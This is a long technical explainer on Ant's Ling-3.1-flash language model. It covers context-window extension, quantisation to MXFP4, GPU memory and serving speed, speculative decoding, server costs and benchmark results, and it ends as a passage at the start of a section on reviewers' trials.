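A model's context window depends on training as well as memory. Ant trained Ling-3.0-flash in stages, on texts of up to 8,000, then 32,000, then 256,000 tokens. Long texts are expensive to train on and relatively rare, so developers often train at a moderate length and extend the window afterwards.

Many models are hard to extend to longer texts because of how they encode position. Their full-attention layers rotate pairs of numbers in the query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, so the score for two tokens depends partly on the distance between them. Some pairs rotate quickly and others very slowly. On a text much longer than any in training, the slow pairs reach new angles, and the scores become unreliable.

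A method called YaRN reduces those angles. To double the window, it halves the speed of the slowest pairs, so that token 262,144 gets the angle that token 131,072 had before. It leaves the fastest pairs unchanged, because they distinguish neighbouring words, and slows those in between by intermediate amounts. It also rescales the attention scores slightly. KDA layers can encode order through their step-by-step updates, so only the MLA layers need YaRN.

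SGLang's guide lists a native window of 128,000 tokens for Ling-3.0-flash, which YaRN doubles to 256,000. This seems to conflict with a training schedule that already reached 256,000, but Ant may have applied YaRN during the last stage of training, in which case both descriptions are right. For the image-and-video version, Hugging Face lists a window of up to one million tokens, whereas vLLM's *Ling-3.0-flash-VL* lists 131,072. Developers should therefore check which window their server setup allows.

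It is unconfirmed how Ant reached a million tokens with Ling-3.1-flash. YaRN is a likely candidate, since it extends Ant's older Ling-2.6-1T from 256,000 tokens to a million, according to SGLang. The same fourfold extension would take Ling-3.0-flash from 256,000 tokens to a million. Ant may also have trained the new model on longer texts, which would be a better sign for quality. A third option would be to leave position information out of the full-attention layers, as Moonshot did in Kimi Linear. In Moonshot's tests, that version did better on long texts than one with rotary position encoding, and it did not need a method like YaRN.

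### How well does the model use a long text?

A million-token window means that the software accepts an input of that length. The model may still fail to find a given sentence in it, and combining facts from distant chapters is harder. These abilities often decline well before the window is full. When Nvidia researchers introduced the RULER benchmark in 2024, they tested models with advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, and only about half still performed satisfactorily at that length.

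Even full attention becomes less precise as a text gets longer. Suppose one token holds the answer and scores 10 points higher than every other token. In a text of 8,000 tokens, softmax gives it 73% of the weight. In a text of a million, it gets about 2%, because the tiny weights of all the other tokens add up. Training can teach a model to produce larger gaps between scores, but this requires suitable long examples.

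There is very little evidence of how well Ling-3.1-flash performs at such lengths. The benchmarks that Ant highlights in its introduction cover office tasks, healthcare, software engineering and terminal use. Some of these tasks may produce long histories, but none was designed to measure recall over a long document. Neither the introduction nor 凤凰网's report gives a score for such a test. Some versions of the Intelligence Index, a composite score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, include questions about sets of documents that total around 100,000 tokens, only a tenth of the window.

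Ant's speed tests used even shorter inputs, averaging about 25,470 and 8,500 tokens according to 凤凰网, or 2.5% and 0.9% of the window. Ant does supply a way to split long inputs across several GPUs, which suggests that it expects customers to use such inputs. Outsiders had little chance to test the full window before the weights came out, because the free trial was limited to 256,000 tokens.

Ant claims that Ling-3.0-flash has strong long-context understanding, but it was more cautious in its own tests. In one version of BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the software has the model summarise the history once it reaches 64,000 tokens, a quarter of the 256,000 the model accepts. The software then discards the original and continues from the summary. There may be other reasons for the limit, such as cost, but it suggests that the model worked at least as well from a short summary as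 from a long record.

A company considering Ling-3.1-flash for very long documents will have to run its own test. It could ask the model the same questions with 50,000, 250,000 and 900,000 tokens of the company's own material, moving the relevant passages between the beginning, middle and end. Some questions should require two or more passages, because a model can find single facts reliably and still fail to connect them. If accuracy falls sharply between two lengths, the shorter one is the safer limit for that kind of work.

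## Why can it run on four GPUs instead of eight, and how fast is it?

Ant stored most of the model's weights in about 4 bits each instead of 8. TechNode reports that this cut the weights from about 534 to 292 gigabytes and the test server from eight Hopper GPUs to four. Hopper is the generation of Nvidia data-centre GPUs that includes the H100, H200 and H20. In Ant's own speed tests, an eight-GPU server generated about 305 tokens a second once an answer had begun, and a four-GPU server handled 1.36 requests a second.

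### How quantisation works

Quantisation saves memory by storing each weight in fewer bits. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible patterns, an 8-bit number has 256, and a 4-bit number has only 16. The software rounds each weight to the nearest value the format allows. Weights in different parts of a model differ in size, so each group of weights shares a scale, a number that stretches or shrinks the allowed values to fit the group.

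The most common version of FP8 uses one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the fraction, so rounding changes a typical weight by at most about 6%. According to SGLang, the FP8 files for Ling-3.0-flash store one scale for each block of 128 × 128 weights, an arrangement called block-FP8. The scales take up almost no space because each one covers 16,384 weights.

MXFP4 is much coarser. Ignoring the sign, a weight can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6 times the scale. The groups are also far smaller, to limit the damage. SGLang describes Ant's 4-bit files for the image-and-video version of Ling-3.0-flash as having one 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, which gives

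(32 × 4 + 8) ÷ 32 = 4.25 bits per weight.

The scale is always a power of two. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.09 and the scale is 1/64. Dividing 0.09 by the scale gives 5.76, which rounds to 6, so the weight becomes 6/64, or about 0.094. A weight of 0.04 becomes 0.047, and a weight of 0.003 becomes zero.

### Why compress only the routed experts?

凤凰网 reports that Ant converted Ling-3.1-flash's routed experts to MXFP4 and left the dense layers in block-FP8. Routed experts make up about 97% of the weights, so compressing the rest would have saved only about 8 more gigabytes.

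The remaining layers are also riskier to compress because every token passes through them, whereas rounding errors in an expert affect only the tokens routed to it.

A test on another model supports this choice. INCModel's *DeepSeek V4 Flash MXFP4 LLMC* compares versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese MoE model whose routed experts all have 4-bit weights. One version keeps the other large layers at 8 bits and averages 84.5% on eight benchmarks. Reducing those layers to 4 bits lowers the score on every benchmark and brings the average down to 83.3%. The largest fall is on a competition mathematics test, from 60.9% to 56.6%. That test probably has only 30 problems, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but the fact that all eight scores fell is fairly convincing.

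Other developers use the same mix. SGLang's *DeepSeek-V4.1* lists 8-bit dense weights and 4-bit routed experts for DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash.

### From 534 to 292 gigabytes

Ant's reported sizes are probably in gibibytes, units of about 1.074 billion bytes that software often labels "GB". That would explain why the model is listed at 534 "GB" when 560 billion parameters, at 8 bits (one byte) each, should take up at least 560 gigabytes. In gibibytes, 534 "GB" is 573 billion bytes, which fits Hugging Face's count of 572 billion parameters for LingSante-3.1-flash, the medical version. Ling-3.2-flash has 572.6 billion parameters and a listed size of 535.2 "GB". Local Model Watch calculates this as 8.03 bits per parameter, which is only possible if "GB" means gibibytes.

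The saving then shows how many parameters Ant compressed. The weights shrank by 242 gibibytes, or about 260 billion bytes. Each compressed parameter went from 8 bits to 4.25, a saving of 3.75 bits or 0.469 bytes:

260 billion ÷ 0.469 ≈ 554 billion parameters

| Part of Ling-3.1-flash (estimated) | Parameters stored | Size in FP8 | Size in the mixed format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 554 billion | 516 GiB | 274 GiB |
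| Everything else | 18 billion | 18 GiB | 18 GiB |
| Total | 572 billion | 534 GiB | 292 GiB |

These estimates come from rounded totals, but they can be checked against Ling-3.2-flash. Local Model Watch lists 72 layers for that model, of which four are dense and 68 have 512 routed experts each. Each token's list has 4,096 numbers and each expert has an internal width of 1,280, so one expert has 3 × 4,096 × 1,280, or 15.7 million, parameters. The experts in the 68 layers have 548 billion parameters in total, and one more layer for predicting tokens ahead would bring that to 556 billion. This is within 2 billion of the estimate for Ling-3.1-flash, so the two models probably have the same arrangement of experts.

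### Why eight GPUs and not five?

Ant has said only that it used Hopper GPUs, which come with different amounts of memory. Besides the weights, the server needs memory for things such as the KV cache and temporary results. The launch commands in vLLM's *inclusionAI/Ling-3.0-flash* let the program use 90% of each GPU's memory. The table applies the same limit to Ling-3.1-flash, using the memory that each type of card typically reports to software.

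| GPU | Usable on four | Usable on eight | Smallest of these servers for FP8 (534 GiB) | Smallest for the mixed format (292 GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H800, 80 GB | 287 GiB | 573 GiB | Eight | Eight |
| H20, 96 GB | 344 GiB | 688 GiB | Eight | Four |
| H20-3e or H200, 141 GB | 504 GiB | 1,008 GiB | Eight | Four |

The FP8 version is about 30 gibibytes too large to run on four 141 GB cards. Its weights would fit in the cards' full memory of roughly 560 gibibytes, but they would leave only about 6 gibibytes per card for everything else. After compression, the same four cards have more than 200 gibibytes to spare.

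Five 141 GB cards would have enough memory for the FP8 version, but the model would be hard to divide among them. Servers usually split a large model with tensor parallelism, which cuts each grid of weights into slices, one per GPU, or expert parallelism, which gives each GPU a set of whole experts. If Ling-3.1-flash has 512 experts per layer and 64 attention heads, like Ling-3.2-flash, both numbers divide evenly by four and eight but not by five, six or seven. Operators therefore go straight from four GPUs to eight, even when the memory shortage is fairly small.

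The most likely card is the H20-3e, a 141 GB version of the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. SGLang's guide to Ling-3.0-flash lists the H20-3e and the H200 as the 141 GB options. According to Local Model Watch, the recommended server for Ling-3.2-flash at its full window has eight of either card. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also describes how Ant served DeepSeek-R1 on the 96 GB H20. This evidence is circumstantial, and the H200 fits the memory figures equally well.

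Ant's saving also doesn't apply to every server. Four H100s would be about 5 gibibytes short of memory under the 90% limit, and raising the limit would leave very little room for users' requests. 杨 notes that the memory needed depends on text length, the number of simultaneous requests and the server's settings.

### Using 4-bit weights on a Hopper GPU

Hopper GPUs can't do arithmetic directly on 4-bit numbers, though Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, can. On cards older than Blackwell, the software has to expand the weights first and loses the arithmetic speedup. AtomicChat's *Ling 3.0 flash NVFP4* explains this for a similar 4-bit format.

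For the 4-bit version of Ling-3.0-flash-VL, SGLang uses a program for Hopper GPUs labelled "W4A16", which stands for 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations (the numbers that represent the tokens). The GPU reads the 4-bit weights from its main memory, expands them to 16 bits in the much faster memory on the chip, and multiplies them by the activations. It keeps the expanded copies only during the calculation, so the server never has to store the whole model at 16 bits.

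Smaller weights can still make the model faster, because a GPU producing one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. For a single user, compressing the routed experts reduces the data read per token by only about a sixth, because in a model with the layout of Ling-3.2-flash they hold only about 8.6 billion of the 25 billion active parameters. With many users, the server reads nearly all the experts at each step, so the reduction approaches the full 45%.

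When the model reads a long prompt, the GPU processes thousands of tokens together, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Hopper does 16-bit arithmetic at half the speed of 8-bit. The 4-bit version could therefore read prompts more slowly than the FP8 version on the same number of cards, unless Ant used a different method for Ling-3.1-flash.

### How much accuracy does it lose?

The accuracy loss from compressing Ling-3.1-flash is unconfirmed, but Ant has tested Ling-3.0-flash in several formats. The 4-bit version in the table compresses only the routed experts, as Ant did with Ling-3.1-flash.

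| Test of Ling-3.0-flash | 16-bit | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 85.0 | 84.0 | 82.4 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 74.5 | 73.4 | 72.3 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 41.2 | 40.4 | 39.8 |
| ArcPrize (abstract puzzles) | 68.8 | 67.2 | 64.2 |

inclusionAI labels the published files for Ling-3.1-flash as FP8, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns. Going from FP8 to FP4 cost Ling-3.0-flash an average of 1.6 points, with the biggest loss, 3 points, on the puzzles. The individual differences are small. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so 1.6 points is about three of them. But the score fell on every test at both steps, which would be unlikely if rounding did no harm.

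The choice of 4-bit format also matters. INT4, which spaces its values evenly, averaged a point higher than FP4 in the same tests, almost entirely because it scored better on the puzzles.

Ling-3.1-flash may lose less, since rounding often affects larger models less. But none of these four tests involves long agent tasks, in which an early mistake can spoil hundreds of later steps. A company that plans to use the four-GPU version for such work should compare it with the FP8 version on its own tasks, perhaps by renting an eight-GPU server for a few days.

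### Response times on eight GPUs

Ant's first speed test measured how long users wait. It ran on eight Hopper GPUs and used simulated production requests averaging about 25,470 input tokens and 224 output tokens. The server already had 76% of the input in its cache. According to 凤凰网, the first token arrived after 604 milliseconds on average, and the average gap between later tokens was 3.28 milliseconds.

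A gap of 3.28 milliseconds is equivalent to about 305 tokens a second. Including the initial wait, an average answer took

604 + 223 × 3.28 ≈ 1,335 milliseconds,

or about 1.3 seconds, so the average over the whole request was 168 tokens a second. The hosted service writes about 210 tokens a second, but that figure comes from a different test under different conditions.

These response times are very good for a model of this size, but the answers were short. If the model first wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning at the same speed, the user would wait another 16 seconds for the answer. Ant also gave only averages, so some users may have waited much longer. It is unclear how many requests the server handled at once, or whether the test used the FP8 or the mixed format. The format matters to anyone hoping to get these speeds from a smaller server.

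### Prefix caching

The 76% figure refers to prefix caching, the reuse of stored results when a request begins with the same tokens as an earlier one. The server reused results for an average of about 19,360 tokens per request and processed about 6,110 new ones.

If waiting time were proportional to the number of new tokens, a request with nothing in the cache would take about 2.5 seconds (604 milliseconds ÷ 0.24) to produce its first token. The real figure could be higher or lower, because some of the delay is fixed and attention takes more work in longer texts. A company whose users mostly upload new documents should still expect a noticeably longer wait than Ant's 604 milliseconds.

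Ant reports similar savings for Ling-3.0-flash. It says that storing caches both on the GPUs and in storage shared by several servers cut the wait for the first token on long inputs by 60% to more than 80%. A hit rate of 76% would give roughly the same reduction. Shared storage helps when a user's next request goes to a different server, which would otherwise have to process the whole history again.

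### Speculative decoding and DSpark

Ant also used speculative decoding to shorten the gaps between output tokens. Normally, the model has to finish one token before it can start the next. With speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes much less time than producing them one by one.

The server keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects. It then adds one token from the large model, so every pass produces at least one token. A common rule for accepting a guess compares the probabilities the two models give it. If the draft model gave a token a probability of 0.8 and the large model gives it 0.6, the server accepts it 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 75%, of the time. After a rejection, the server picks the replacement in a way that exactly corrects for the draft model's bias. In principle, the output therefore has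 the same distribution as the large model's ordinary output, and a poor draft model only slows generation.

On Ling-3.0-flash, olka-fi measured 2.70 tokens per pass with the model's built-in prediction layer. The server accepted 56.5% of the guesses overall but 94.3% of those in the first position. These figures imply three guesses per pass, because 3 × 0.565 gives about 1.7 accepted guesses and the large model adds one token. If Ling-3.1-flash also averaged 2.7 tokens per pass, each pass in Ant's eight-GPU test would have taken about 9 milliseconds.

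DSpark, the method Ant used for Ling-3.1-flash, comes from DeepSeek and Peking University, where Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DSpark*, developed it. The version in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* has a draft model of only three layers, which looks at the last 128 tokens. It works in four steps:

1. The draft model calculates scores for the next five tokens in one pass.
2. A small extra component adjusts each guess to fit the one before it. Otherwise the draft could combine the start of one phrase with the end of another.
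3. Another component estimates how likely the large model is to accept each guess if it has accepted the earlier ones.
4. A scheduler decides how many guesses to check, based on those estimates and how busy the server is.

For example, suppose the estimates for the first three guesses are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The chance that the large model accepts all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 43%. Checking the third guess makes sense on a server with spare capacity, but a busy server could use that capacity for another user's request.

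Ling-3.0-flash may not get the full benefit of this design. Ant published a separate DSpark draft model for it that can guess up to eight tokens, though vLLM recommends seven. But vLLM's guide turns off the variable checking in step 4, because developers have validated this kind of hybrid model only with a fixed number of guesses. One complication is that the server must restore each KDA memory to an earlier state after rejecting a guess. It is unconfirmed whether Ant used variable checking for Ling-3.1-flash.

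Speculative decoding helps less on a busy server, which has little spare capacity for checking guesses it may reject. SGLang's settings for Ling-3.0-flash turn it off when the goal is to serve as many users as possible. vLLM (2026) compared several drafting methods on AMD GPUs and found the effect on speed also varied with the model, the workload and the number of guesses. Code and standard phrases are generally easier to guess than unusual prose, so Ant's 3.28 milliseconds may not hold for other kinds of text.

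Ant also sped up the model with operator fusion, which combines several small GPU operations into one. The GPU then doesn't have to write each intermediate result to memory and read it back.

### How many requests can four GPUs handle?

The second test measured capacity. With an average of about 8,500 input tokens and 800 output tokens per request, four Hopper GPUs handled about 1.36 requests a second. According to 凤凰网, at least half of the requests had to get their first token within 3 seconds, and 90% of the gaps between later tokens had to be shorter than 70 milliseconds.

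| | Eight-GPU test | Four-GPU test |
|---|---|---|
| Average input | 25,470 tokens | 8,500 tokens |
| Average output | 224 tokens | 800 tokens |
| Share of input in the cache | 76% | Not reported |
| Wait for the first token | 604 ms on average | Under 3 seconds for at least half |
| Gap between later tokens | 3.28 ms on average | Under 70 ms for 90% |
| Requests per second | Not reported | 1.36 |

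At 1.36 requests a second, the four GPUs processed about 11,560 input tokens and generated about 1,090 output tokens every second, shared among all users. A gap of 70 milliseconds between tokens is only 14 tokens a second, so a user at both limits would wait 3 seconds for an answer to start and another 56 for it to finish. That output speed is still faster than most people read, but it is slow for an agent that has to make 50 such calls in a row.

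At 1.36 requests per second, about 80 requests would have been in progress at any time if each took the full 59 seconds. The real number was probably lower, since most requests should have finished sooner. The same rate could support an office of about 400 people if each person sent one request every five minutes and the requests were evenly spread. Real traffic comes in bursts, so a sensible plan would allow for fewer people.

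Ant's two tests can't show how much slower the model runs on four GPUs than on eight, because they differ in the length of the inputs and outputs and probably also in the number of simultaneous users.

The missing cache figure is a bigger problem. At 50 billion operations per token, processing every input and output token would take about 630 trillion operations a second, not counting the extra work in attention. Four H20s have a theoretical maximum of about 590 trillion with 16-bit arithmetic and twice that with 8-bit, and software rarely gets close to the maximum. Four H200s can do almost 4,000 trillion with 16-bit arithmetic. If Ant used H20s, as seems likely, a large share of the input was probably in the cache. A company with fewer repeated inputs would then get less than 1.36 requests a second from the same cards.

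### Splitting long inputs across GPUs

Ant provides two methods for very long texts, prefill context parallelism (PCP) and DCP. PCP speeds up reading the input by giving each GPU a different part of the text.

Splitting the text into four equal parts would give the GPUs unequal work, because full attention compares each token with all earlier ones. The GPU with the last quarter of the text would do 7/16 of the comparisons, and the one with the first quarter only 1/16. A common solution is to cut the text into eight equal pieces and give each GPU one early and one late piece: the first and eighth, the second and seventh, and so on. Each pair requires a quarter of the comparisons. KDA layers need a different approach, because each piece starts from the memory left by the previous one. The GPUs can calculate how each piece would change the memory and then combine those changes in order.

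DCP stands for decode context parallelism, which vLLM (2026) explains in a post about another model, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. While the model writes its answer, DCP divides the cached tokens among the GPUs, so the server stores only one copy of the cache in total. With ordinary tensor parallelism, every GPU needs a complete copy, because all the attention heads in an MLA layer use the same compressed cache. If Ling-3.1-flash has nine MLA layers, like Ling-3.2-flash, and the same cache width as Ling-3.0-flash, a million tokens would take up about 10 gigabytes on each GPU without DCP, or 41 gigabytes across four.

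Each GPU then calculates attention over its own share of the tokens and returns a partial average, together with the total weight behind it. The server combines them:

output = (s₁o₁ + s₂o₂ + …) ÷ (s₁ + s₂ + …)

Here o₁ is the first GPU's average and s₁ is its total weight. If one GPU returns an average of 10 with a weight of 3, and another returns 2 with a weight of 1, the combined output is 8. A single GPU with the whole cache would have calculated the same result, apart from rounding. The exchange takes time at every step, so DCP is most useful when long texts would otherwise fill the memory.

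### Software support and independent deployments

Ant provides instructions for SGLang and vLLM, and has improved the model's support for JSON Schema, a standard way to describe the fields that software expects. The improvement makes it easier to connect the model to existing business systems, which may reject a request with a missing or misnamed field.

Experience with Ling-3.0-flash suggests that operators should check software versions carefully. vLLM's standard release supports that model from version 0.28.0. Before that, users needed a modified copy. According to olka-fi, the address on Ant's model card did not exist, but AtomicChat listed the same address as working. Speculative decoding also required a further patch to vLLM, according to olka-fi.

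Independent measurements are available mainly for Ling-3.0-flash, which fits on one GPU in 4-bit (INT4) form. vLLM's guide describes a test of the INT4 version on a single H200. The files took up 77 gigabytes, and the server needed almost six minutes to start. The model generated 159.5 tokens a second for one user and 973 a second in total for 16 simultaneous requests, or about 61 for each. The hosting company Baseten offers the INT4 version on two H100s, with a context window of 256,000 tokens and up to 32 simultaneous requests.

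These deployments show that Ant's general approach works outside the company. They don't confirm the speeds of Ling-3.1-flash, which has almost five times as many active parameters. They also use INT4, whereas Ant chose MXFP4 for the larger model.

### What would a server cost?

Rental prices for Hopper GPUs vary widely by provider, region and length of contract. If one GPU cost $3 an hour, for example, four would cost $8,640 for a 30-day month and eight would cost $17,280. Ant's compression would then save $8,640 a month, as long as four GPUs could handle the traffic.

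At the full rate of 1.36 requests a second, the four-GPU server would answer 4,896 requests an hour, at about a quarter of a cent each. But few companies have steady traffic day and night. If the server averaged 10% of capacity, each request would cost about 2.5 cents, because the rent stays the same when the GPUs are idle. These figures leave out staff time and any spare server for breakdowns.

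## How well does it perform, and at what price?

The main outside evidence of Ling-3.1-flash's quality comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which had given the model 41 on its Intelligence Index by mid-October. The firm also measured an output speed of about 210 tokens a second and calculated a price of about $0.19 per million tokens. *个人智能体爆火！蚂蚁发新模型接招，实测编辑部小助理上线* (杨京丽, 2026), a review for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (智东西), gives all three figures. 凤凰网 and DoNews published the same score and speed within a day, in such similar wording that they probably took them from Ant's announcement, so the reports amount to one measurement.

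### What the Intelligence Index measures

Artificial Analysis occasionally changes the tests in the index, so scores from different versions are not comparable. By late October the firm was using version 5.0, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes as a weighted average of nine tests in four categories, with each category worth 25%.

| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight |
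|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 office tasks that end in finished files | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 657 tasks that automate work in online business software | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 100 tasks based on long PDF documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 changes to open-source software | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 tasks in a terminal | 10% |
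| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 scientific tasks in a terminal | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 difficult physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 factual questions | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 questions, half on knowledge and half on reasoning | 10% |

A 20-point gain on FrontierCode raises the index by 3 points, while the same gain on GDP.pdf raises it by only 1. The model can use tools in six of the nine tests, which together carry 70% of the weight. The index therefore mostly measures how well a model works as an agent, which is one of the main uses Ant intends for this one. Artificial Analysis also keeps private five tests that make up 60% of the total. This makes it harder for developers to train on the questions.

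A FrontierCode answer gets zero if it fails any blocking check, and an AutomationBench task gets zero if the model breaks a guardrail, even if it finishes the job. A score of 41 therefore doesn't mean that 59% of the model's work is useless. AA-Omniscience gives two-thirds of the weight to correct answers and one-third to a low hallucination rate, so a model loses points if it tends to make up answers when it doesn't know.

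The index has two gaps that matter to likely users of Ling-3.1-flash. Its tests are mainly in English, whereas many of Ant's customers work in Chinese. It also includes little testing on long documents. Artificial Analysis has moved its older long-document test, AA-LCR, to its legacy evaluations, so only GDP.pdf remains, at 5% of the index.

### Which version produced the 41?

None of the reports from mid-October mention the version, which determines whether the score is good or poor. The table lists some other scores from Artificial Analysis. The November scores come from two of its 2026 pages, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* and *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

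| Model | Developer | Score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-3.0-flash | Ant Group | 38 | August |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | 52 | August |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | 57 | August |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | 41 | Mid-October |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 | November |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 | November |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | November |

The index clearly became harder between August and November. Otherwise Qwen3.8 27B, a small model that fits on a single data-centre GPU, would be 8 points better than Muse Wonder, which Meta introduced in October as one of its two most capable models. In version 5.0, Artificial Analysis replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1, FrontierCode 1.1 and the original CritPt with newer editions, and it uses only the hard problems from the new CritPt. These changes would explain lower scores.

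If Ant's score of 41 comes from version 5.0, Ling-3.1-flash is 3 points behind Muse Wonder and 5 ahead of Muse Ember, which would be a strong result for a model that anyone can download. If it comes from the version used in August, Ling-3.1-flash is 11 points behind Qwen3.8 27B and only 3 ahead of its own predecessor.

Version 5.0 is more likely. Artificial Analysis was using it within two weeks of Ant's announcement, and a model with almost five times as many active parameters would probably have gained more than 3 points on the same tests. But this is an inference, and the versions used for the November scores are also unconfirmed. Readers can get a more reliable comparison by looking up all the models on the same day on Artificial Analysis's website, where the scores are most likely to come from one version.

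Even on one version of the index, small gaps mean little because several of the tests have few tasks. If a model succeeds on about 40% of the tasks in each test, the choice of tasks gives its index a standard error of roughly 1.7 points. The science tests contribute the most to this error because they carry a quarter of the weight but have only 110 problems between them. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because all models face the same tasks. Even so, a 3-point gap to Muse Wonder could still partly be chance, though the 24-point gap to Claude Fable 5.2 is too large for chance to explain.

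### Did 560 billion parameters buy much?

Ling-3.0-flash would be the most useful comparison because the two designs are similar. 机器之心's *让AI造城市，一口气干活十几个小时，蚂蚁百灵Ling-3.1-flash把AI带进真实工作流* (2026), a review by the Chinese AI news outlet (also called Jiqizhixin), reports that Ling-3.1-flash uses eight of 512 routed experts plus one shared expert for each token, and has seven KDA layers for every MLA layer. Ling-3.0-flash has the same expert layout but five KDA layers for every MLA layer, so the larger model relies even more on the fixed-size memory.

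A version 5.0 score for Ling-3.0-flash would show fairly directly what Ant gained from the extra size and the new training. Without one, the best evidence is how Ling-3.0-flash compared with its rivals in August. It was 14 points behind Qwen3.8 27B, which has less than a quarter as many parameters, and 19 behind GLM-5.3-Flash.

Sparsity doesn't explain the gap to Qwen3.8 27B. Ant's own researchers estimate that a model as sparse as Ling-3.0-flash should predict text about as well as a dense model with seven to nine times its active parameters, or 36 to 46 billion, which is more than Qwen3.8 27B has in total. But they measured text prediction, while the index depends heavily on later training in reasoning and tool use. Alibaba probably did better at that stage or had better data.

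Another rival, Qwen3.8 27B, is probably dense, because its name lacks the second number that Alibaba usually adds for active parameters in MoE models. It would then use about 27 billion parameters per token, close to the 25 billion of Ling-3.1-flash, and need about as much computation for short texts. But at 8 bits per weight it takes up only about 27 gigabytes, compared with about 560 for Ling-3.1-flash. The larger model is worth the extra memory only if it is noticeably better.

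GLM-5.3-Flash, an MoE with 320 billion parameters, is closer in design. It needs less memory and less computation per token than Ling-3.1-flash, and in August it scored 50% higher than Ling-3.0-flash. Ant would have had to improve its model a great deal in two months to overtake it. Jiqizhixin calls 41 quite a good score for an open model, but the reviewers don't compare it with either of these rivals. A company should test both rivals before renting four or eight GPUs for Ling-3.1-flash.

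### Ant's own benchmarks

inclusionAI highlights four benchmarks in the model card: GDPval-AA v2.1, HealthBench Professional, FrontierSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0. A score for GDPval-AA appears in 网易's *这个双十一，百灵新模型干起活来不烧心* (2026), a review by the AI news outlet QbitAI (量子位), which gives Ling-3.1-flash an Elo rating of 1673. The scores on the other three are unconfirmed.

GDPval-AA is Artificial Analysis' version of a test that OpenAI introduced in 2025, with tasks based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations. A typical task ends in a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Such work has no single correct answer, so graders compare the results of two models and pick the better one. The Elo system, which comes from chess, converts many such comparisons into ratings:

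expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rival's rating − model's rating) ÷ 400))

Based on its GDPval-AA rating, Ling-3.1-flash should win about 64% of comparisons with a model rated 1573 and about 36% with one rated 1773. An Elo rating is meaningful only relative to other models' ratings, and which models Ant compared with Ling-3.1-flash is unconfirmed. It is also unclear whether Artificial Analysis or Ant ran the test. GDPval-AA is not part of version 5.0 of the index, so once rivals' ratings are known, the rating could add some information to the model's index score of 41.

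QbitAI writes that Ling-3.1-flash keeps a relative lead on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's benchmark for professional medical information and communication, but gives no number. The original HealthBench grades answers against criteria written by doctors. A high score on the Professional version would not establish that the model is safe to use with patients.

The other two benchmarks test technical work. FrontierSWE has complex software engineering problems, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 has tasks that the model must complete by typing commands. Terminal-Bench results are easier to check independently because Artificial Analysis also runs the benchmark for its Intelligence Index. It runs each of the 66 tasks three times, uses an automatic test to decide whether each result works, and reports the average share of tasks the model solves in a single attempt. Each task is worth about 1.5 percentage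 points in a single run.

Developers can get quite different results on such tests without changing the model, because an agent also depends on the software around it. That software controls which tools the model has, how long it may work and what happens when its history gets too long. Ant's settings for the four benchmarks are unconfirmed. For Terminal-Bench, the result from Artificial Analysis is a better guide for buyers, because the firm tests competing models under its own rules.

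### Two very long programming jobs

Ant has also publicised two jobs that took the model most of a day. In one, according to Jiqizhixin, the model translated an image library from the programming language C to Rust. The new version had to work with existing C programs, produce identical pixels, split work between processor cores and use SIMD, instructions that process several numbers at once. After about 20 hours, the new library passed all 30 checks and ran 8.015 times as fast as the original.

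In the other job, the model wrote a native compiler for the language Lua. According to QbitAI, it worked for about 17 hours, repeatedly revising the code, and the compiler passed 97.8% of a separate set of tests.

These are impressive jobs for a model with downloadable weights. The agent software probably discarded or summarised earlier work along the way. At 210 tokens a second, the model could have written almost 13 million tokens in 17 hours, and writing for even a tenth of that time would have filled its million-token window.

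These examples are weaker evidence of what a customer can expect, because Ant chose them and it is unclear how many similar attempts failed or how much help the model had. If the original used only one processor core, splitting the work between eight could by itself account for most of an eightfold speedup. A compiler that fails about one test in 45 would need more work before anyone could rely on it.

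### Design Arena

Design Arena is a website where people compare what different models make from the same request and vote for the result they prefer. The site then converts the votes into a rating for each model, much as GDPval-AA does with its comparisons. According to DoNews, Ling-3.1-flash had these places among models with open weights in mid-October:

| Category | Place |
|---|---|
| Data visualisation | Third |
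| Mobile apps in React Native | Third |
| 3D design | Third |
| Game development | Third |
| SVG images | Fourth |
| Websites | Fifth |

React Native is a toolkit for building phone apps, and SVG is a format for images that stay sharp at any size.

Ranking in the top five in six categories is more convincing than doing so in one, because the model is unlikely to have been lucky in all six. Users also chose the requests, so it is hard for a developer to prepare for them. But a rank doesn't show how far the model is behind the leader, and this list leaves out the closed models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Voters also judge mostly by appearance and a quick trial, so they would rarely notice an app that stores passwords insecurely or code that other programmers can't follow.

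### What happened when reviewers tried it?

Zhidongxi gave the model four tasks based on the work of its own newsroom. It reports success on all of them.

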